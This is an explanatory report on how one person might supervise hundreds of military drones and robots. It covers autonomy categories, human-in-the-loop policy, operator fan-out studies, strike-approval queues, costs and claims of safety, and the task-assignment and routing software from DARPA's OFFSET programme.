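# Controlling hundreds of military robots and drones at once: how it works, what it costs, how safe it is, and what reliance on AI risks

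## What it means for one person to control hundreds of machines

An uncrewed system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with nobody aboard. A person may steer it over a radio link, its own software may steer it, or the two may share the work. Most military drones still need at least one person each, and often a small crew. Armed forces want one person to direct dozens or even hundreds of machines while software steers and coordinates them.

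The United States is setting up a four-star headquarters for drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the headquarters to reach its first working capability. The Pentagon has also offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's order into tasks for many different uncrewed systems, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*.

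### Three arrangements of control

In the simplest arrangement, one person steers one machine remotely. The operator of an FPV ("first-person view") drone watches its camera feed and flies it by hand, usually until it crashes into a target. Ground robots mostly work the same way. According to Military Times' *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots* (2026), Ukrainian troops used them for more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026. It reports that a person almost always controlled the robots, usually over the Starlink satellite network. If terrain, distance or jamming (drowning out the radio signal) cuts the link, most remotely steered machines crash or drift off course, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

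A person supervising many machines sets goals and limits and steps in when needed, but does not steer. In *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Richard Drake gives examples of the orders a supervisor would give: circle and search this area, investigate that contact, place a decoy here, strike there. Software then plans the routes, keeps the machines from colliding and coordinates their work. The supervisor authorises attacks and gives the machines new tasks as the situation changes.

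A machine can also act alone, with no one steering or watching it after launch. This does not require any intelligence. The home-made drones that attacked Russian bases in Syria flew to fixed satellite coordinates, and Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* likened them to wind-up toys loaded with explosives. It is much harder to build a machine that receives only a goal, then plans its route, finds a target and decides how to attack it. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded one that does all of this, and that Russia's V2U attack drone comes closest. Yet they call the V2U "fully autonomous" in the same passage, which suggests that even specialists use the phrase loosely.

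One flight can use more than one of these arrangements. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a Ukrainian cargo delivery system in which software plans the routes and flies the drones until the last minutes, when the operator takes manual control of each one.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a given function without a person's input. Most machines are autonomous in some functions but not others. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sorted the autonomy in existing weapons into five categories: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines or with people) and health management (a machine's monitoring of its own condition). For an armed drone, it helps to split the mission further and ask whether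 a person or a machine flies, navigates, finds possible targets, chooses among them and carries out the final attack.

Two Ukrainian drones described in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* (August 2026) automate almost opposite parts of a mission. A small Mavic quadcopter with an add-on module from the company Sine Engineering flies itself to an observation point, stays for 30 to 40 minutes and comes back, while the pilot only turns the camera and does the observing. An FPV drone with "auto-capture" needs a pilot to fly it to the target area and pick the target, after which software locks on and guides it in. Both are partly autonomous, but only the Mavic's kind of autonomy gives the pilot much time for other machines.

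A force can therefore get much of the way to one-to-many control without letting software choose targets. Andrii Chulyk, chief executive of Sine Engineering, estimates that 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance. Chulyk sells reconnaissance modules, so the figure deserves some caution, but long flights out and back take up a lot of pilots' time.

Asking about each function separately also guards against misleading demonstrations. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of a test in which one lead drone and three followers struck three mock tanks within seconds. The narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

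### In, on and out of the loop

People in the field describe a human's role in the decision to use force as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which is the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* matches these phrases to categories in US policy, which are based on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is. The categories come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the governing US directive.

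With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive calls such weapons "semi-autonomous" and allows their software to find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. The Patriot air defence system, for example, can pick out targets by itself, but by design a person has to press a "Confirm" button before it fires, as The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* explains.

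With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The directive makes special allowance for weapons of this type that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, when a person might not react in time. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no human action after activation. US policy classes both types as autonomous weapons, even though an operator can stop the first.

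Under the policy's definitions, weapons still count as semi-autonomous when an operator selects a "specific target group" for them to attack, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Selecting every tank of a certain model does not qualify. One operator's decision about a particular group can therefore lawfully cover many strikes.

Whether a person is "in the loop" also depends on which part of the process the loop covers. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires. The missile then flies to an area of sky, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the guidance.

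The number of machines a person supervises therefore doesn't determine who decides to use force. Someone supervising fifty drones might approve every strike, while a lone drone might attack without approval. In practice the two are likely to affect each other, since more machines leave less time for each approval. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The terms may also change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The following month, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* complained that people who use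 the existing categories routinely confuse them.

### Drone groups, swarms and light shows

A drone group is any set of drones that someone runs through one interface, even if the drones exchange no information with one another. A swarm is a group of machines that share information and divide the work among themselves, so that if one fails, another can take over its task. The Ukrainian cargo drones form a group because the operator switches between them on one screen. Central software gives them routes that prevent collisions, but this does not by itself make them a swarm.

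Swarms vary widely in sophistication. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint of a March 2026 Economist article, starts with the simplest rule, which stops all the weapons from attacking the same target. Britain's Brimstone missile has had a version of it for more than 20 years. In a salvo, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. V2U drones do something similar by sight. The colour of each drone's wings marks its place in the queue, and if a drone sees the one ahead of it miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and take the drones behind it along.

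The number of drones in the air does not show how many one person controls or how advanced a swarm is. By that count, one person would already control tens of thousands of drones in a light show. DroneXL (2026) reported that a Chinese company set a record in February 2026 by flying 22,580 drones at once from a single computer. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously*, a separate category that does not require a single computer, lists 33,615 drones over Sichuan in May 2026.

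Drone shows are a poor measure of how many machines one person can control, because nobody steers the drones during the show. According to the documentation for Skybrush, a software package for such shows, designers draw the choreography on a computer beforehand. The software checks that the drones will stay far enough apart and that no manoeuvre exceeds what they can physically do, then writes a separate flight path for each one. During the show, each drone follows its stored path, timed by the clock signal from navigation satellites, and the drones do not communicate with one another. Staff on the ground can interrupt the flight over three independent links, but they have nothing to decide if all goes well.

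Stored flight paths work for drone shows because the organisers know everything in advance and nobody is trying to stop them. An enemy moves, hides, shoots drones down and jams the satellite signals that a show relies on. According to DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge*, a military swarm has to share information, adapt to losses and make decisions without a single point of failure. Some show companies claim to use more than stored paths, and the Sichuan organisers describe "distributed control" of a single swarm. But a record number of drones in the air at a show is not evidence that one person could direct that many in a fight.

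### How many people a drone needs today

In combat, each drone normally needs at least one operator, and usually a larger crew. Even the smallest drones can need up to six people, including maintenance staff, unless they fly a preset route, according to The Economist's article in The Straits Times. Bondar and Mande similarly say that it takes three to six people for one FPV drone to hit one target, and they list the jobs: a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive payload, and a commander who decides on the attack. For older, larger drones, Drake gives a figure of up to 150 to 200 people each, counting the maintenance, piloting and targeting crews needed for sustained operations.

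Software that lets one pilot handle several drones removes only some of the jobs. If one pilot flies the drones of five four-person FPV teams, the number of people needed falls from 20 to 16. If one commander and one sensor watcher can also serve all five drones, the total falls to eight, five of whom are engineers preparing payloads. Automation can also add work. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, told the outlet Oboronka that automatic launch from ground robots creates technical problems and needs more people, according to Euromaidan Press.

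Forces have several reasons for wanting to change the ratio anyway. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and its leaders see drones as a possible remedy, according to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute. Ukraine also uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and Drake estimates that training a single operator takes three to four weeks, so training enough operators for thousands of machines takes a lot of time. The revised US doctrine cites the pace of future warfare as a reason why forces may need completely autonomous systems, and a Ukrainian soldier told The Economist that coordinated drones had stopped massed assaults that might have been too fast for drones flown singly. Commanders also want fewer casualties, and Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, hopes eventually to replace infantry with robots. Rescuing people can also require large forces. After the United States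 lost an F-15E over Iran in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS.

### Two claims to test: cheaper and safer

Supporters claim that forces built in this way cost less than crewed ones, and official language now reflects that claim. Vincent reported that the approved mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command includes "cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". An exchange ratio compares what an attacker spends with what the defender spends or loses, so a cheap drone that destroys a tank has a very favorable ratio. But the price of that one drone excludes the drones that missed, the crews, the radio links and the software. A fairer measure is cost per effect, meaning everything spent to achieve one result, compared with what a crewed force would spend to achieve the same result.

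One-person control of many drones must also be compared with flying the same kind of drones with one operator each. Drones can be cheap however they are controlled, so their low price should not be counted as a saving from one-person control, which can make each drone more expensive. Chulyk estimates that an AI drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, against about $700 for a piloted night FPV drone with auto-capture. On hardware alone, the AI drone would have to do the work of roughly three to four piloted drones to break even. Sine Engineering argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones in hard missions, which would justify the higher price if combat results confirmed it.

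Claims that these forces are safer should be judged separately for soldiers and civilians. For soldiers, deaths and injuries across the whole force should be compared with those in a crewed force doing the same job. The count has to include the people who launch, repair and supply the aircraft, who may work within the enemy's reach. Using a drone for a mission that no commander would have given to a crew doesn't reduce casualties, because no crew would have been at risk. The comparison should also cover individually piloted drones, which already keep pilots out of the cockpit without anyone having to supervise a hundred machines at once. For civilians, the comparison is with the crewed aircraft, artillery or individually piloted drones that would otherwise have attacked the same targets, and it has to include harm from accidents as well as mistaken strikes.

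## How many machines one person can attend to

A person can look after several machines only if each can work by itself for a while. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) gives a formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle at an acceptable level of performance. Fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls too low. Interaction time is how long the person needs to understand the machine's situation and give it new instructions.

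### The fan-out formula

Suppose a machine can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. One cycle lasts 100 seconds, so the machine takes up a tenth of the person's time, and ten such machines take up all of it. In general, each machine's share of the person's time is the interaction time divided by the length of the whole cycle. Fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

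If each of 100 machines still needs 10 seconds of the operator's attention, one round takes 1,000 seconds, so each machine has to operate alone for 990 seconds, or sixteen and a half minutes. A drone searching an empty field might manage that, but one in combat probably would not.

A high fan-out does not always mean that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to run into trouble, but it also gets less done. More capable software can even make things worse if it is hard to instruct. They give the example of a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts orders only as statements in formal logic, which take so long to write that the operator gains nothing.

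### One order for many machines

The 990-second figure applies when the person instructs each machine separately. If one 10-second order covers 20 machines, each machine takes only half a second of attention. The person gets through all 100 in 50 seconds, so a neglect time of 49.5 seconds is enough. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) describe a control system they designed around such group orders. One user commanded 174 air and ground vehicles with it in a 2021 field experiment.

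How much effort a group order saves depends on the task. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify tasks by "command complexity", or how a person's effort grows with the number of machines. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for five machines as for 500, if the machines can divide the area among themselves. The effort of approving targets grows in proportion to the number of machines, because each target needs its own decision.

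An operator's effort grows faster than the number of machines when their actions have to be coordinated. If two robots push a box from different corners, a push by one turns the box, so the operator must correct it with the other and then go back to the first. Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (2010), cite an experiment in which controlling two robots remotely for this task took all of an operator's attention. Sycara and Lewis give the military example of setting the routes of several aircraft by hand so that they attack at the same moment.

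One mission can contain all of these tasks. A supervisor might send 100 drones to search a valley with a single order, then have to decide separately about each thing they find. Group orders also limit what the supervisor can ask for. Sycara and Lewis note that designers fix most of a swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes the swarm hard to influence once it is running.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes an online game in which players pushed an object through a maze with up to 500 simulated robots, all of which received the same command. Players finished fastest with about 130 robots. In another version, players who saw only the group's average position and spread did better than players who saw every robot. One person can evidently steer a very large group as if it were a single object, as long as no robot needs its own instructions.

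### Early experiments

*Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood, tested the formula with simulated robots in a maze. Each player had to find ten targets with 18 robots, deliberately more than anyone could use. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a second type bounced off and kept trying, and the most capable planned a path around whatever their sensors could detect. Players competed in groups of eight for cash prizes because some earlier volunteers had made little effort for their pay. Olsen and Wood then counted how many robots were active on average.

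On average, players kept 1.5 of the simplest robots active, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planning ones. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the figure for planning robots rose to 9.1. With a lower-resolution display that forced players to scroll, it fell to 4.0. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, the average dropped from 2.5 to 0.9, so players could not keep even one active all the time.

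Olsen and Wood's measured averages ranged from 0.9 to 9.1, depending on the robots, the maze and the screen, so their study gives no single limit. Becker and colleagues later summarised it as finding a plateau at about eight robots, beyond which extra robots added little, but Olsen and Wood drew a plateau only to illustrate the concept.

In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008), people controlled four, eight or 12 robots in a simulated urban search-and-rescue task. They performed better with eight robots than with four, but worse with 12 than with eight. Workload, the total demand on the person, rose with each increase, and each robot achieved less. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reported the same result. Both papers relate this pattern to earlier studies that suggested a limit of eight to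 12 robots for direct human control.

That limit applies to people who both plan the robots' routes and watch the cameras for victims. Wang, Hsu and colleagues concluded in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (2010) that navigation was the limiting task and the best one to automate. In the study by Wang, Lewis and Chien, each of 30 pairs of people ran 24 simulated robots for 25 minutes. Pairs whose robots planned their own routes found an average of 15.9 victims, compared with 12.3 for pairs who set the routes by hand. The pairs who set routes by hand never gave a route to about four of their 24 robots.

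The pairs with self-navigating robots, however, let victims pass out of a camera's view unmarked about 70 times, compared with 43 for the pairs who drove their robots manually. They also took longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot, 31 seconds instead of 19. Their robots covered more ground, so they found more people, but they struggled to keep up with the video. An armed force that automates flying and leaves people to watch the camera feeds should expect a similar problem.

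### Waiting and not noticing

The fan-out formula assumes that a machine gets attention as soon as it needs it. In practice, a person can solve only one complex problem at a time, and may not notice that a machine has a problem at all. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

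With no waiting, this gives the same answer as the original formula. But in the example with 90 seconds of neglect time and 10 seconds of interaction time, a 20-second wait cuts the fan-out from ten machines to four.

To measure the delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones followed planned routes, which the operators changed as threats and targets changed. Once an operator turned to a drone with a problem, dealing with it took 81.5 seconds on average. A drone waited another 35 seconds if the operator was busy with a different one. If the operator had not noticed that it needed help, it waited 263.7 seconds.

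Including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% reduction came from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even in that version, participants overlooked drones that needed a new plan.

Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, and the simulation compressed a strike lasting hours into 30 minutes, so the percentages and seconds will not carry over exactly to a real mission. Unnoticed problems would still probably be a large source of delay with 100 drones, since they were already the largest source with four.

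### A queue of strike requests

If 100 drones each send one person a target approval request every ten minutes, that person receives ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each decision. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the person can handle only two requests a minute, which is enough for 20 drones.

Even 20 drones are too many, because controlling them leaves the person no time for anything else. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly when people were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit reduces the number to 14.

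Requests are also unlikely to arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and every check takes exactly 30 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 35 seconds for 14 drones, 135 seconds for 18 and 285 seconds for 19. With 20 drones, the queue keeps growing. A moving target could be gone before the person reaches the request. Drones that arrive in an area together may find their targets together, and if 100 of them sent requests at once, the last would wait almost 50 minutes.

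The order in which operators handle requests makes some difference. Sycara and Lewis describe experiments in which robots reported faults to an operator. Operators did better when they saw the whole list than when the software showed them one fault at a time in order of arrival. Putting the quickest repairs first also gave better results than order of arrival on most measures. For strikes, though, a quickest-first rule could leave the most doubtful cases until last.

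More people would help, since they can divide independent decisions among themselves. The 100 drones in the example would need eight approvers if each approver is to be busy no more than 70% of the time. Wang, Lewis and Chien note that sharing one pool of robots can prevent one person from being overloaded while another has nothing to do. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) examines a similar arrangement in civil aviation, with teams of remote pilots jointly managing a larger number of aircraft.

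A force that wants to keep a single approver has to change how attacks are approved. One approval could cover a whole group of targets, as US policy allows for a specific formation of tanks, or the drones could attack without individual approval. The approver could also spend less than 30 seconds on each check, but this would risk automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny.

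### FleetScape: 5, 10 and 15 drones

Better displays might let people keep track of more machines. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a mixed-reality headset that shows the operator a three-dimensional miniature of a city with the drones moving through it, alongside a flat map and a status board. The operator can enlarge the area around one drone, change its route or fly it by hand while the others continue on their own.

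Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, used it to inspect five simulated buildings with 532 inspection points. Each pilot flew seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. Drones sometimes lost their satellite position and stopped until the pilot intervened. Xu and colleagues paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilot what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. The fleet totals in this table are the averages per drone multiplied by the number of drones.

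| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload reported by pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Going from five drones to ten almost doubled the work done, but the pilots' awareness of the drones' condition fell sharply. They could still say fairly well how the inspection was going, but they knew much less about which drones had stopped and why.

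Going from 10 to 15 drones added only about 100 inspected points. The operator's limited attention may explain only part of this, because 15 drones covered about 90% of all the points and some may have been running out of work. Olsen and Wood call this effect task saturation.

With five drones, the pilots adjusted routes to speed up the inspection, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and reacted to alerts. One pilot described running through a mental checklist over and over. Most of the professionals thought five drones was a realistic number for actual flights, although others preferred ten and some amateurs liked 15. One licensed pilot said that "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator".

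Before the main test, Xu and colleagues used the fan-out theory to choose the fleet sizes. Each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. They call this an upper bound, because radio delays, poor video and greater danger would make the interactions longer and more frequent. They consider 5 to 10 drones a more practical range.

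The estimate depends heavily on how often the drones need help. It assumes that each drone loses satellite positioning 0.4 times in seven minutes and that the pilot takes about 38 seconds to deal with each loss. If jamming raised the rate to four times in seven minutes and nothing else changed, including the drones' autonomy, the same calculation would give a fan-out of about 2.4.

### When the size of the swarm changes

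Military drone groups also change size during a mission, as drones crash, run low on power or join from elsewhere. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how people respond to such changes. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

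In one online study, 16 people watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In another, 18 people watched clips of 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared each rating with ratings of the same number of drones when the previous clip had also shown that number.

After a small decrease in the number of drones, people tended to report a higher workload than the new number would normally cause, as if some of the earlier strain remained. After a small increase, they tended to report a lower workload than the new number would normally cause. Both effects were modest, and they faded when the number changed by eight or more. Small changes had little influence on accuracy, but accuracy fell after large increases and improved after large decreases. Participants described large increases as stressful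 or disorienting.

If the result holds for real missions, an operator who loses two drones out of 20 doesn't immediately feel the benefit of having fewer to watch. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones in small steps where possible, and using a large change to clear the leftover strain. A commander may be able to choose how reinforcements arrive, but the enemy partly determines how many drones are lost at once. The experiment tested only monitoring, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can do most of that in practice, while operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

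### What laboratory tasks leave out

None of these experiments had a live enemy. Olsen and Wood acknowledge that players trusted their robots more than they would trust real ones, because the robots never crashed or broke down. Xu and colleagues exclude military missions, emergencies and unfamiliar surroundings from their conclusions, and suspect that their pilots sensed less danger than they would in real flight. An enemy can jam or shoot at many drones at once, so that they all need help at the same time. The fan-out formula uses averages and does not capture such peaks in the operator's workload.

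The sessions were also short, and a test lasting seven or even 30 minutes cannot show what happens on a long patrol when most drones require no attention for hours. In *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Hussein and Abbass (2018) review studies showing that performance suffers when people have too little work as well as too much, because people who only watch become slow to step in. They also found that people can take a long time to regain their understanding of the main task after an interruption, and an operator with 100 drones can expect many interruptions.

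The laboratory figures are too pessimistic in some respects. Many participants were students with two hours of training or less, and a trained military operator would probably do better. The older experiments also used far less capable software than a force could install now. The estimate of 8 to 12 robots is for direct control, not group orders, so it is more useful for tasks that need separate attention for each machine than for sending a group to search an area. In field studies by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on systems of AI agents.

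## How software turns one order into hundreds of movements

One order can direct many machines only if software fills in what the order leaves out. If a commander tells a group of drones to "watch this building from all sides", the software has to work out which drones should go, where each should hover, how they will avoid one another and what to do when a battery runs low.

Two industry teams built systems for OFFSET, a DARPA research programme, that work out these details. Taranta and colleagues describe Northrop Grumman's system, which one person used to command 174 vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the system built by a team led by Raytheon BBN.

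### From the mission to the motors

OFFSET divided command into four layers: mission, tactic, primitive and algorithm. The mission is what the commander wants to achieve, such as finding out who is using a building. People still do most of the work at this level. On Northrop Grumman's team, a commander set the objectives and made the plan, and a separate operator turned it into tactics for the swarm.

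A tactic is an instruction to a group of machines. The Raytheon BBN system has a standard tactic called "Surveil" for watching a building. It calls for a set number of aircraft with forward-facing cameras to film the walls, and one with a downward-facing camera to film the roof. Tactics can also contain other tactics. Taranta and colleagues give the example of a "breach", which combines watching a building, entering it, exploring it and securing it.

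A primitive is something one machine does, such as flying to a given point while avoiding threats. Several can run at once. While one moves the machine, another tracks its surroundings, and a third can interrupt the flight to engage a threat the machine cannot escape. An order to move could therefore end in an attack that nobody ordered, unless the designers or the supervisor rule it out.

Algorithms connect the primitives to the hardware. They recognise objects in the video, estimate the drone's position and set the speed of each motor, typically hundreds of times a second. Five quadcopters watching one building have 20 motors between them, so a single order produces thousands of motor commands every second.

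The layers let people work on one part of the system without understanding the rest. Taranta and colleagues found that many tactic designers are not roboticists and prefer to treat a robot as something that can find its own way. They can write a tactic that sends machines to a set of points and leave the lower layers to control the wheels or rotors.

### Which drone goes where

In the Raytheon BBN system, a central program called the dispatcher turns tactics into instructions for individual vehicles. The supervisor can name the vehicles or let the dispatcher look for ones that have the right equipment and are close to the building. The make of drone doesn't matter for most tactics, as long as the camera points the right way. A dispatcher can also rule out any drone without enough charge to fly there, do its share of the watching and return.

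The software must still decide which drone should watch which side. Suppose a ground robot already covers the south side, and three drones are available for the other three sides. The flying times in this table are in seconds and are invented for illustration.

| | North side | East side | West side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Drone B | 25 | 60 | 70 |
| Drone C | 50 | 40 | 45 |

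A central solver compares complete assignments of drones to tasks. Three drones can share three tasks, one each, in six ways. The best sends A east, B north and C west, with a total flying time of 100 seconds and the last drone arriving after 45. With 100 drones and 100 tasks, the number of possible assignments has 158 digits, but a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. The problem gets much harder when each drone has to do a series of tasks, and software then usually finds a good answer rather than the best one.

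In an auction, each drone's software calculates how long the drone would take to reach each side and sends those times as bids. The simplest version awards one task at a time to the lowest bid. Drone A wins the north side with 20 seconds. The lowest remaining bid is C's 40 seconds for the east side, so B gets the west side at 70. The total is 130 seconds instead of 100, and the west side goes unwatched for 70 seconds instead of 45. The auction gave A the only side close to B, although A could have reached the east side almost as quickly.

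A better auction lets drones outbid one another. Each side of the building has a price, which starts at zero. A drone chooses the side with the lowest sum of flying time and price. It then raises that side's price by the gap between its first and second choices, plus one second. In the example, the auction takes four bids:

1. A chooses the north side (20 seconds, against 30 for the east) and raises its price to 11.
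2. B would pay 36 for the north side (25 plus 11), which still beats 60 for the east. It takes the north side from A and raises the price to 36.
3. A would now pay 56 for the north side, so it chooses the east side at 30 and raises that price to 27.
4. C would pay 86 for the north side, 67 for the east and 45 for the west, so it chooses the west side.

This is the same assignment that the central solver found. In general, the extra second in each bid can raise the total above the best possible by at most one second per task.

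Both methods depend on what the designers choose to minimise. Minimising total flying time can give a different plan from minimising the time until the last drone is in place, and a commander who says only "watch this building" has not specified which to minimise.

### Routes, collisions and replacements

Once the drones have been assigned positions, they need routes. In the Raytheon BBN system, aircraft climb above the buildings and trees, cross the area at that height and then descend to film the walls. The descent is the difficult part, because power lines and bridges between buildings may be in the way. Each vehicle plans its route as it moves, building a tree of possible paths and revising it as new obstacles appear.

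A route that is safe for one drone may cross another's. One common solution, conflict-based search, first plans every route separately and then looks for places where two machines would meet. When it finds a conflict, it bars one machine from that spot at that moment and replans that machine's route. The Raytheon BBN dispatcher prevents conflicts centrally for some tactics, while for others the vehicles receive one another's positions and keep themselves apart. Satellite navigation errors make these positions approximate, so the machines need generous gaps between them.

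Watching a building for a long time also requires a steady supply of replacement drones. A drone that can fly for 30 minutes and needs five minutes to travel each way can watch for 20 minutes, so keeping one on each of the building's four sides takes 12 flights an hour. Adams and colleagues describe a "swap" function that automatically sends another robot to take over when a battery runs low.

A drone that suddenly stops transmitting is harder to deal with, because it may have crashed or just lost its link. If the software waits too long to replace it, one side of the building goes unwatched, but replacing it too quickly may put two drones in the same place.

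### Central and distributed coordination

A central dispatcher needs a working link to every machine and recent information about each, but it can compare all the options and produce one consistent plan that the supervisor can inspect. To assign 100 drones, it needs only 100 position reports, since it can calculate the flying times itself.

Central coordination fails when vehicles lose their communication links. The Raytheon BBN vehicles communicated over a mobile phone network and needed a clear line of sight to its base station, so they periodically lost contact. According to Taranta and colleagues, the Raytheon BBN team found that this increased the risk of collisions, because neighbouring vehicles could exchange messages only if both were connected to the access point. Northrop Grumman's early version relied on fixed Wi-Fi points, which staff had to install before each exercise after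 surveying the site. Even then, the concrete buildings created large dead zones.

With distributed coordination, the machines divide the work among themselves, so the loss of one computer does not stop the group. Each machine needs enough computing power to make its own decisions and a way to communicate with its neighbours. Northrop Grumman switched to a mesh network, in which machines pass on messages for one another. The standard messaging software then could not handle more than a few tens of machines, and the team had to replace it.

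Distributed coordination can also fail when machines have different information. If jamming splits a group in two, each half may send a drone to the north side, or one half may have no drone with a suitable camera. Russian V2U drones have a similar problem when they lose sight of the drone ahead and attack out of turn. A supervisor may also find it harder to learn why a group made a particular choice, since no single computer made it.

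Practical systems combine central control with decisions made on each vehicle. In the Northrop Grumman design, the control station runs the tactics, while software on each vehicle handles the bidding and carries out the tasks. The Raytheon BBN system assigns tasks centrally but lets vehicles plan their own routes. A sensible design would keep decisions that need an overall view at the centre and let each machine make those that cannot wait for a communications link, such as how to avoid a collision.

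### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition

Operators of both DARPA systems had to learn a special interface. Northrop Grumman's users drew gestures on a map, and Raytheon BBN's users wore a virtual-reality headset. The Pentagon now wants software that accepts ordinary language, so troops without special training can command a mixed group of robots and drones.

The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a competition on 13 January for software to coordinate autonomous vehicles, with up to $100 million in awards. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, runs the competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The software must accept voice, text or touch commands and work with vehicles from any manufacturer.

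The competition has increasingly difficult rounds, or "sprints", and a company that fails one is eliminated. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases over six months, starting with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. The later phases include sharing information about targets and, in the Pentagon's phrase, "launch to termination".

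One sample order in the guidance to companies, quoted by Breaking Defense, requires drones to hold position, save battery and await further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry out this short order, the software has to know where Line Bravo is and what counts as a threat. The order does not specify what the drones should do if a threat crosses the line. The guidance also requires the software to work when communication links are intermittent, and not to mislead operators into thinking they are in control.

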